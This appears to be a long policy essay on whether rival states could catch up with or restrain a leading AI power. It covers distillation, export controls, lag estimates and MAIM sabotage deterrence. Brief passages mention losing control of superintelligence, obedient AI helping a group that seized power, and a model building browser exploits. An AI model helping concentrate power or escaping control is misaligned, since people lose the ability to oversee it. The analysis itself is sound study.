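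American companies strengthened their defences against distillation in 2026, which provided a rough test of how much Chinese developers depended on it. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports that Chinese companies released no flagship model for more than two months after Kimi K3 came out in July, and that some people concluded they had relied on distillation all along. On 24 October, Kimi's developer Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro, which the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked fourth in the world. Moonshot had already attributed K3's gains to its own new architecture, and 佘 takes K3.1 Pro as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models owe everything to distillation.

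Raschka's figures support the same conclusion. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind. But Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences improved, or found a way around them, so this one release doesn't show how much distillation contributes.

Developers who publish their weights give everyone else a finished model. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private, so open weights mostly help followers copy from one another. If B published the weights of a model three months behind A's, D would go from nine months behind A to three, at least while B kept releasing new models. D would still need chips to run the model on a large scale.

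A model that is months out of date can still be useful to a follower. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from security patches that had not yet reached users.

Engineers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that talent still moves between leading companies and between countries. A recruit from A could tell B which experiments failed, which A would be unlikely to publish. But the recruit can't bring A's data centres, and experience of training models on huge numbers of chips is less useful to an employer that has few.

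Stealing the weights would save B the whole cost of training, but B would have only a copy of one model while A went on improving. Suppose the theft closes the gap completely, and B then progresses at a fraction r of A's pace. After t months,

B's lag = (1 − r) × t

If B copied A's model and then progressed at half of A's pace, it would be three months behind again after six months, so it would have to steal a new model every six months to keep its lag within three months. If automated research left B at only a tenth of A's pace, it would have to steal one about every three and a third months. Copying could bring B level with A, but B would need its own discoveries to get ahead.

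Trade spreads technology too. Davidson thinks it is unrealistic to stop another country from getting a few chips, phones or robots and taking them apart. Taking a chip apart reveals something about its design, but a follower still needs the machines and skills to make chips in large numbers.

He expects a lot of diffusion even without theft, because AI would be most valuable in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. He imagines American AI teaching workers in Germany to build robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would be in Germany and could build the next generation there. If several American companies competed to provide the AI, German firms might also keep most of the profit.

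None of these channels gives a follower as much computing power as the leader. Since 2022 the United States has received about seven times as much as China. Bogaart and colleagues report that new capacity is doubling every nine months. At that rate, China would take a little over two years to reach the current American level. Chinese models are much less than two years behind, so copying, more efficient methods and China's own discoveries have presumably made up for much of the shortage. The shortage would matter more if AI did the research, because with a seventh of A's chips, B could run only about a seventh as many AI researchers, even if it had stolen A's model.

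### How far behind followers are

Lags have been short for years. Raschka has calculated the lag for major open-weight models going back to 2024, as of the day each model's weights came out.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
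| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

These releases show no steady trend. The shortest and longest lags belong to models that came out within four weeks of each other.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. For each day in the 2026 period, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. When it required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the 2026 lag rose to six months.

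The choice of rule matters so much because companies release models weeks or months apart, and two models rarely score exactly the same. The pseudonymous writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that analysts will overestimate or underestimate the lag depending on whether they compare the follower with the nearest leading model below or above it. Epoch AI's October 2026 cybersecurity figures, which Mantell and Stewart report, are an example. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160, between GPT-5.4's 157 in March and GPT-5.5's 162 in April. Barry therefore puts the lag at six to seven months. The best closed models had reached 171 by October, though some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

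Other cybersecurity tests give different estimates of the lag. According to The Decoder, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on a set of 70 tasks from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a lag of about four months. At the start of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar capabilities become available without safeguards.

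Kimi K3 did much worse on another set of tests, in which British and American government testers examined its hacking ability (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its overall score was 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Moonshot had claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

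The best single estimate of the gap between the United States and China is probably Epoch AI's average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. An American government evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, put that model about eight months behind in April 2026. Raschka's 93-day gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro was also measured against an American model, so China's newest flagship may be closer than the average.

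Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a different impression. It states that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", and Business Today (2026) quotes its figure of 2.7% for the American lead in March 2026. A small difference in score can still represent months of work. On Epoch AI's index, the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models was only about 5% of the leading score in May, but it took four months to close. The Stanford report also finds that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, which does conflict with Epoch AI's record.

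### Why the real lead may be larger

All these figures compare models that outsiders can test, but Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their best ones for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Suppose company A finishes a model in June and releases it in September, and company B releases an equally good one in December. B appears to lag by three months, but if it released its model as soon as it was finished, the true lag was six months.

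Followers can also have better models than the record shows. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available 11 days before its weights were, so it was 53 days behind when measured from its first release, rather than 64. The public lag understates the real lag only if the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does, which a leader planning to dominate its rivals would have good reason to do.

Public tests may also understate how far followers trail. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. If so, private tests are a better guide to what the models can do.

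An average lag can also hide a sudden jump by the leader. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity when it appeared in April 2026. Six months later, GLM-5.3 still scored five points below it. If a state had kept a model like this secret, its rivals might not have known how far behind they were.

### Whether a leader could stop the copying

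A leader can try to keep followers short of chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Export controls don't depend on keeping research secret. If B knows exactly how A trained its latest model but has only a seventh as many chips, it may still be unable to train an equivalent one in time.

The controls take time to work because followers keep the chips they already have. Followers also get smuggled chips, which tilmanr and Schaeffer list among the American contributions to Chinese AI, and may be able to rent computing power in another country. The controls also give followers a stronger reason to make their own chips and use them efficiently. The lags measured so far haven't clearly grown since 2022, but nobody knows how short they would have been without the controls.

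Davidson thinks controls of this kind are the most likely way for any group of countries to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies would have to keep AGI itself, as well as chips, from authoritarian countries. He doubts that the United States would do the same to other democracies, because this would make everyone poorer and conflict with many Americans' values.

Secrecy would require even more control. American companies would compete to sell AI and the products it designed, and the government would have to block many of those sales. That would reduce the companies' revenue and might send their customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson suggests that a small group that had seized power could enforce this secrecy if obedient AI systems had replaced the officials and employees who might object. He is very unsure how fast technology would spread after AGI, or how much effort would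 be needed to prevent that spread. Researchers at RAND represent this kind of spread with a diffusion parameter in their growth model.

Even if investors or a government covered a secretive project's losses, as Kokotajlo suggested, a project that stopped selling its AI would lose much of its feedback from users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies learning directly from that feedback as a way for closed laboratories to pull ahead of open models. A leading project therefore has to choose between the money and data it gets from selling its best model and the protection from distillation it gets from hiding it.

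Kokotajlo also argued that automation would make secrets easier to keep, because fewer people would be doing the research. With a few dozen people in the project instead of several thousand, B would have fewer engineers to hire away and fewer potential spies to recruit. A smaller staff would do less to prevent theft of the model, which might take only one person with the right access, or a hacker with no inside help. AI systems that do research also leave records of their work, and a thief who obtained them might learn more than any single employee knew.

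Better AI could help A protect its computers, but it could also help B break in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it unknown which side it will eventually help more. They doubt a company could reach the highest levels of security within a few months, so A would have to begin work on security well before it had anything decisive to protect.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and held a monopoly until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, just over four years later. Soviet scientists drew heavily on American work. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, a general account of how it had built the bomb, and the Soviet authorities had it translated. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first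 Soviet bomb was a close copy of it.

Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building an atomic bomb. Without it, the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years. Soviet physicists could have designed a bomb themselves, and stolen plans couldn't supply the uranium, the reactors or the plants for extracting plutonium. The reactor that produced the plutonium for the first test didn't start up until 1948.

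Uranium was the nearest equivalent to today's advanced chips. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up a joint trust to buy as much of the world's supply as they could. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had little good ore. But Soviet forces found uranium in Germany at the end of the war, and mines in eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia soon provided more. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, had predicted in 1944 that another capable country could catch up in three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, about four years after the first American test.

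The United States did not turn its nuclear monopoly into domination. In 1946 it proposed to put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected its terms. The bomb didn't stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, or the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin that June. American leaders also had less power than a monopoly suggests, with about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. They never used them to threaten the Soviet Union into stopping its own bomb programme.

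The Soviet Union survived partly because its scientists caught up and partly because the United States had few bombs and showed restraint. Owning an atomic bomb didn't make the next one easier to design, whereas AI that did its own research could become far more capable within months. A seven-month lead in AI could then be worth more to the leader than its four-year lead was to the United States.

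## The case that rivals can stop the leader by threat or attack

If copying left B too far behind, B could try to slow A down. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that powerful states would sabotage any AI project that seemed likely to give a rival dominance. They think the prospect of sabotage could deter A from seeking dominance.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

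They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in reply. Under MAIM the main target is A's AI programme, not its cities. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the threat as an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical attacks to broader hostilities that endanger much more than AI.

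In this argument, a bid for dominance would lead rivals to threaten or attack the leader. Hendrycks's main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. Rivals would fear a recursion because the leader might keep control of the resulting superintelligence and use it to dominate them, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone, including its own allies.

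Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, sabotage under MAIM has to come before A succeeds, because a finished superintelligence might be able to block it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that AI programmes are vulnerable enough for sabotage to work. Data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be hidden easily underground, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

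Ideally nobody would attack. A would expect sabotage, give up its bid for a monopoly, and negotiate limits that also applied to B. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, since states have the means and the motive. They want to make the threat less volatile with inspections, regular talks about red lines, and restraint in fortifying data centres. They hope deterrence would prevent a destabilising race for some years, until states could agree on something easier to verify.

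### Why a declining state might attack

Fearon's point that states may fight because neither can trust the other to keep a deal is known as the commitment problem. The problem is worst when one side is about to become much stronger and could then demand better terms. Another political scientist, Robert Powell, emphasised that it leads to war when shifts in power are large and rapid.

A simple model shows how large the shift has to be. Suppose A and B compete for a prize worth 1 in every period. B would win a war with probability p1 if it fought now and p2 if it waited. The winner keeps the prize for good, and war reduces B's payoff by c in every period from then on. B values each period at a fraction δ of the one before, so receiving 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − δ) today.

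If B attacks now, it can expect

(p1 − c) / (1 − δ)

If it waits, the most A can offer is the whole prize for this period, which is worth 1. From the next period A is stronger, and needs to give B only as much as B could get by fighting then. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ(p2 − c) / (1 − δ)

B attacks if the first amount is larger, which simplifies to

p1 − δp2 > (1 − δ)(1 + c)

Suppose δ is 0.9, c is 0.2 and p1 is 0.5, so the right-hand side is 0.12. If B expects its chance of winning to fall to 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.41 and B attacks. If B expects its chance to fall only to 0.45, the left-hand side is 0.095 and A can offer B enough to prevent an attack. With these values, B attacks if it expects its chance to fall below about 0.42.

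Attacking now is worth 3 to B in both cases. When p2 is 0.45, the option of fighting later is worth 2.25 today, so A must give B at least three quarters of the current prize to prevent an attack. When p2 is 0.1, B would expect to lose more than it gained by fighting later, so it would have to settle for nothing then. B would therefore attack now even if A offered it the whole current prize.

The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If B's chance fell from 0.5 to 0.1 in eight equal steps, the left-hand side would never exceed 0.095, and A could concede enough at every step to keep the peace. The concessions would shrink as B weakened, and B would end up with nothing, even though it never had a good enough reason to fight.

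In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney regards advanced AI as a particularly severe commitment problem. A state that breaks a treaty usually risks losing trade and allies, but nobody could punish a state that had a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks a country that alone had superintelligence would more likely than not gain such an advantage. One reader replied that the chance was below 10%, mainly because nuclear forces would be hard to disable.

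A might be able to make a binding promise by training its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that the AI would have to block any attempt to build a successor that lacked this rule. B would need some way to check whether A had done this, and A might not want to limit itself in this way.

### How likely an attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied when AGI might lead to preventive war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter about AI research, quotes the four variables in their framework:

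- the characteristics of the expected shift in power
- how effective the various preventive strategies would be
- how much those strategies would cost
- whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable

In the model above, p2 reflects the shift in power, p1 the effectiveness of an attack, and c its cost. The model assumes that A will use its strength against B, so it has no equivalent of the fourth variable. B would have much less reason to attack if it trusted A to leave it alone.

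Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. That counts against MAIM, which relies on followers to act before the leader succeeds. Followers may be less likely to attack because they have to act on a forecast, while a state that already has AGI knows what it stands to lose.

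Leaders' beliefs could change these odds. According to the passages Clark quotes, the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting reward for being first. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports something similar from a RAND exercise in which people recommended American responses to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. People in an exercise don't bear the consequences of their advice, so this is better evidence about which beliefs matter than about what a government would do.

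So far, Chinese experts don't seem to hold those beliefs. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay for RAND, Mazarr says most reports suggest that these experts see a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

Delaney estimates probabilities for a case in which the United States leads and China considers sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of all three. Multiplying only the first two gives a 42% chance of a delay of at least six months, whether or not the United States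 then backs down.

These figures are much less reassuring than Burdette and Demelash's judgement, but they also cover cyberattacks and covert sabotage, which might never lead to war. The figures are one person's estimates, and the last two depend on each other, because China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to hit back instead of backing down.

### Seeing the lead in time

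B can't threaten a project it doesn't know about. Satellites can show roughly how much computing power a data centre has, but not which algorithms are running inside. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that A might hide its data centres or spread the work over many sites. Even if B could see everything, it might misjudge how dangerous A's AI was. MIRI points out that even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that a model can improve a lot after its initial training.

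Hendrycks and Khoja reply that B would have time to find out. They say that, in most projections, a recursion takes months to years to reach superintelligence, and that weak security would let well-funded intelligence services follow what was happening. Suppose B needs two months to notice a recursion, two to confirm it and decide what to do, and one to carry out an attack. B would have a month to spare if the recursion took six months, but would be too late if it took four. The leading American companies already keep some of their best models private, which would delay detection and leave B less time to act.

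Delaney points out that B's chances are best when AI progress is moderately fast. If progress is very fast, B may notice too late. If progress is slow, B has plenty of time but may have no need to attack, since A might never get far enough ahead to dominate B.

A rival could threaten sabotage to demand inspections from the leader. MIRI calls this circular, because the rival needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat, and needs a believable threat to get the inspections. The rival could avoid this problem by threatening something it can already see, such as the leader's wider economy, but it would then be threatening a much larger conflict.

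Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that a rival would attack at the right moment, which is what matters for neutralising a lead. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Kreps argues that uncertainty before AGI arrives is the main source of danger, and that a faster and more open race might be safer.

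### Drawing a red line

Unlike a nuclear attack, which everyone would recognise, the automation of AI research happens gradually. A could let its AI systems do slightly more of the research each month without ever taking a step that seemed worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this salami slicing. MIRI adds that fully automated research would be a very late place to draw the line, because research just short of it might already be close to producing a decisive advantage.

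Hendrycks and Khoja think a limit on large fleets of AI systems designing the next generation by themselves would be clear enough. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise limits. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. Nobody has tested that threat by bringing down the American power grid. If talks failed to make B's limits clear, a mild act of sabotage could serve as a warning.

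Their example is an easier case than the one MIRI describes. Rivals can comply with the American warning by continuing to leave the grid alone, but A would have to stop or at least slow work that its companies already do and that most people consider legitimate. If the line were vague, A could cross it by carrying on as usual, and B might not realise for months that it had been crossed.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are easier to monitor than the capabilities of a model. This would mean losing some of the benefits of advanced AI, or at least waiting longer for them, and B would have to accept the same limits. B might also find it harder to justify attacking a chip factory than a project that was plainly close to superintelligence.

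### Doing lasting damage

In the model of a declining state, a war is assumed to settle the matter for good, but sabotage may only delay A. If B corrupted a model during training, A could go back to an earlier version, and if B damaged a data centre, A could rebuild it or move the work elsewhere. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

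MIRI's author also describes simulations in which people played the American and Chinese governments. The two sides commonly sabotaged each other, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. The author had never seen espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes stop AI development completely, though there were few games. Slowing both sides equally would still leave B behind.

How long an attack must delay A to be worthwhile depends on how much B loses by attacking. Suppose that A is about to achieve dominance, and that B receives half of the prize in each period until then and nothing afterwards. With δ at 0.9 as before, a delay of one period is worth 0.5 to B, two periods 0.95, and three periods about 1.36. If A's retaliation would reduce B's payoff by 1, an attack is worthwhile if it delays A by three periods but not if it delays A by two. But a short delay could be worth much more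 if B used it to catch up with A. If the two then stayed level indefinitely, B's half of the prize would be worth 5.

In our example B is three months behind, so a six-month delay to A would put B in front, provided A didn't sabotage B in return. D is nine months behind, so it would still be three months short of A's current level when A resumed work. Sabotage therefore helps close followers most, even though they have less need of it than rivals further behind.

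Delaney suggests that an attack could have effects beyond the physical damage. If B had tampered with A's training, or merely claimed to have, A might no longer trust its own AI with military tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja add that A would have to spend heavily on protection even if B never attacked, which would leave less for research.

Delay might still fail to deter A. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state that halts its programme is essentially as badly off as one that loses it to an attack. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to A and a sabotaged programme is worth nothing. If backing down is also worth nothing, A should race as long as it has any chance of success. If A could keep a restrained programme worth 30, it should race only if it thinks the chance of sabotage is below 70%. If sabotage also caused wider damage worth −100 to A, that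 threshold would fall to 35%.

Hendrycks and Khoja's answer, which resembles the case of the restrained programme, is to direct the threat at especially risky methods such as recursion, leaving A free to continue other AI work. MIRI doubts that the chance of successful sabotage would be high enough to deter A, given how much A stands to gain. It expects that B would have to threaten wider damage, which would make MAIM much more like an ordinary threat of war.

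### Fear of retaliation

A rival also has to consider how the leader would respond. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on a data centre would be more provocative than a cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Delaney adds that the United States might mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one, and that an attack could seem more hostile than China intended because AI facilities are so closely tied to the rest of the economy and the armed forces.

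Hendrycks and Khoja reply that B could begin with mild, covert measures and escalate only if A ignored them. They expect states to become more tolerant of sabotage as they come to see a bid for superintelligence as a threat to their survival. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. But the leader in an AI race, unlike Iran, could probably answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

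Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM can work even if A never discovers who sabotaged its project, because A would still know that the project was likely to fail. Secrecy would protect B from retaliation, but it would also make sabotage harder to use as a warning, since A might blame an accident or the wrong country and not learn what B wanted it to stop doing.

In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. States are evidently willing to attack data centres in some circumstances. But those centres were outside American territory and a conflict was already under way, so the attack is weak evidence about whether B would start a war by striking A at home. Delaney expects such attacks to seem less outlandish if the two countries are already fighting, for example over Taiwan.

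Each rival might wait for another to attack, because the attacker would face the retaliation while the other rivals shared the benefit. D may have the strongest motive to attack, because it has little chance of catching up. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leader or stealing its models.

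### Resilience and restraint

Two RAND publications from 2026 propose making such attacks less useful and less tempting. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace then depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM keeps both sides constantly ready to strike first. If A could protect itself as soon as it had superintelligence, B would have to attack before then, possibly on poor information.

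His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and would offer reassurance about how they meant to use AI. The United States would also gather better intelligence, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society and its AI infrastructure more resilient. For AI infrastructure, resilience means dispersing and defending facilities and keeping spare capacity. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry, and new ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Rideout aims to avoid disaster however AGI arrives, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

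Burdette and Demelash likewise favour dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity, because an attack that is unlikely to work is less tempting. Hendrycks and Khoja instead want AI projects to remain visible and vulnerable, and fear that a hidden, heavily fortified race would cause panic. Fortifying a programme would also take time, and B might attack before A had finished.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would let one state dominate. If he is right, a rival loses little by promising not to attack, and the leader may be able to make concessions as the balance shifts. But if recursive self-improvement gave the leader a sudden, large advantage, resilience would protect the leader's AI programme just when the rival most needed to stop it. The rival's own resilience would help it withstand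 an attack, but would not stop the leader's economy from outgrowing the rival's.

### Whether nuclear retaliation already protects weaker rivals

In his essay in Kreps and colleagues' collection, Fearon argues that even a state with an enormous AI-driven lead in wealth and conventional weapons could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. On this view, a nuclear-armed rival can let the leader develop superintelligence and still deter invasion, so it has less reason to attack.

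To remove that protection, A would need the kind of first strike and missile shield that Pimpale describes, or a way to stop D's leaders from giving the order to launch. Both the strike and the shield would have to be nearly perfect. Suppose D has 300 warheads, and A has a 95% chance of destroying each one on the ground and a 90% chance of intercepting each survivor. On average, 1.5 warheads would get through. If the outcomes were independent, A would have a 22% chance of escaping without a hit. With both success rates at 99%, that chance would be 97%.

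Even a 97% chance of success would be barely enough for the cautious leader described earlier, which valued nuclear retaliation at −1,000 and needed to be more than 96% sure of success. In reality the outcomes would not be independent, because one undetected submarine could launch many warheads. A could not realistically test the whole operation in advance, which Fearon treats as one of the main obstacles, according to Kreps and colleagues. D could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its command systems off outside networks, and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable an entire arsenal, and that an attempt might leave dozens of warheads ready for use.

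The case for nuclear protection is therefore strong for now, but it would be much weaker if AI let A build the necessary sensors and interceptors faster than D could respond.

D might also attack because it wrongly believes that A is close to achieving this. Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. Brundage warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its deterrent.

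Nuclear weapons are best suited to deterring threats to a state's survival. A would be less likely to believe that D would start a nuclear war over lost markets or a trade dispute, since D would probably be destroyed in return. If B and C had no nuclear weapons, they would have to rely on D to retaliate for them, and A might doubt that D would sacrifice its own cities to protect theirs.

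## The case that a coalition of weaker states can restrain the leader

Besides relying on D's nuclear weapons, B, C and D could combine their trade, industry and armed forces against A, as European states did against Napoleon's France. Whether such a coalition could restrain A in an AI race would depend largely on how early it acted and whether A could buy off its members.

### Balance-of-power theory

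Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will prevent any one of them from dominating the rest. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz reasoned that no world government protects states, so each must look after its own survival. When one becomes too strong, the others build up their own strength (internal balancing) or form alliances (external balancing). Waltz expected weaker states to join the weaker side if they could, rather than bandwagon (join the stronger side), because the stronger side endangers them.

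Ordeshook, Niou and Rose modelled these alliances mathematically in *The Balance of Power* (1989). In the simplest version, states divide a fixed total of strength, and any state or alliance with more than half can defeat all the others. A system is stable if no state risks losing its sovereignty.

Suppose state A has 45% of the total strength, state B 30% and state C 25%. A is the strongest, but B and C together have 55% and can stop it. If A has 55%, B 25% and C 20%, B and C together have only 45%, and A can take over both. The threshold is half of the total strength, as it was for output in Davidson's argument.

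B has a selfish reason to protect C. In the first case, A could propose that it and B conquer C and split C's 25 units. If A took more than 5 of them, it would have more than half of the total and could conquer B next. B should therefore refuse unless it gets at least 20 of the 25. C could also protect itself by giving A 5 units. A would then have exactly half, and B could not help A take any more without enabling A to conquer B too.

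That arrangement would last only as long as A grew no faster than the others. Even without the gift, A would outweigh B and C combined if it became only a little over 22% stronger relative to them. AI could produce such a shift without A conquering anyone or persuading anyone to change sides.

States don't always balance against the strongest power. Stephen Walt argued that they balance against the state that most threatens them, which may not be the strongest. The historian Paul Schroeder denied that balancing was the usual response, and Robert Powell found no general tendency to balance in a game with three states. Schweller argued in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that states often join the stronger side, hoping to share its gains. Italy, for example, entered the Second World War on Germany's side in June 1940, when France was close to defeat.

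### Why no coalition formed against the United States

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States became much stronger than any other country, and many scholars expected the others to combine against it. Waltz still thought in 2002 that the United States could not prevent a new balance of power from forming, and Christopher Layne suggested that the Iraq War might be the beginning of serious balancing. Simms's *Introduction* (2011) to a journal issue on the subject compares the absence of such a coalition to the dog that didn't bark in a Sherlock Holmes story.

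Brooks and Wohlforth, in *World Out of Balance* (2008), explain the absence of a balancing coalition by its cost. They argue that as a state approaches dominance, its growing strength gives others more reason to balance against it. Once it passes a certain threshold, balancing becomes so expensive that further growth makes a coalition less likely.

According to their figures, the American share of the great powers' defence spending rose from 47% in 1991 to 66% in 2006. To match the American total in 2006, the other great powers together would have had to nearly double their spending. The United States was spending about 4% of its output on defence, compared with an average of 7.5% during the Cold War. If it had returned to that average, the others would have had to more than triple their spending to keep up. Most of them were also American allies, so a coalition that included them all was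 never likely.

Walt's theory implies that other countries didn't balance against the United States because they didn't feel threatened. Brooks and Wohlforth disagree. They think China and Russia would probably have balanced if they had been as strong as the United States, even if they were sure it would not attack them. The absence of a coalition fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence about how states would treat a leader that plainly threatened their independence.

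Other critics say that balancing has since begun. When Brooks and Wohlforth restated their argument in *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), critics replied that American officials doubted they could meet their commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at once, despite a defence budget of nearly $1 trillion. They added that the United States was seeking help from India and Japan against China, which it would hardly need if nobody could constrain it.

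The case differs from an AI race in two ways. The United States became dominant because its main rival collapsed, so other states had little chance to act before it passed the threshold, whereas A's rivals might have months or years of warning. Brooks and Wohlforth were also considering how hard it would be to match American strength, and it may be much easier to deny a leader something it needs. Layne treated balancing as a matter for great powers, because only they could stop another great power from dominating. Advanced chips may be an exception, since several of the countries that supply them are fairly small.

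### A pact among middle powers

Most proposals for an AI coalition concern middle powers, countries that have substantial economies or armed forces but cannot match the United States or China in AI. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), Amadori and colleagues expect one of three outcomes if AI automates its own development and the superpowers don't agree to stop: one superpower dominates the world, a trailing superpower attacks before it is too late, or people lose control of AI. A middle power acting alone probably couldn't prevent any of these.

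In a later paper, Amadori and colleagues proposed an agreement that would let middle powers act together. Its members would accept inspections and limits on their own AI research. They would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a country continued with dangerous research, members would jointly tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right to use force in self-defence. This coordination is meant to make penalties predictable and stop a superpower from retaliating against one member at a time.

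The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world output and at least 20% of the world's population. Until then members would have no obligations under it, so no country would have to confront a superpower almost alone. The European Union and Britain together produce about a fifth of world output, but have only about 6% of the population. Adding Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would raise the population share to roughly 9%. The agreement would therefore need India, or several other populous countries whose interests might be quite different from Europe's.

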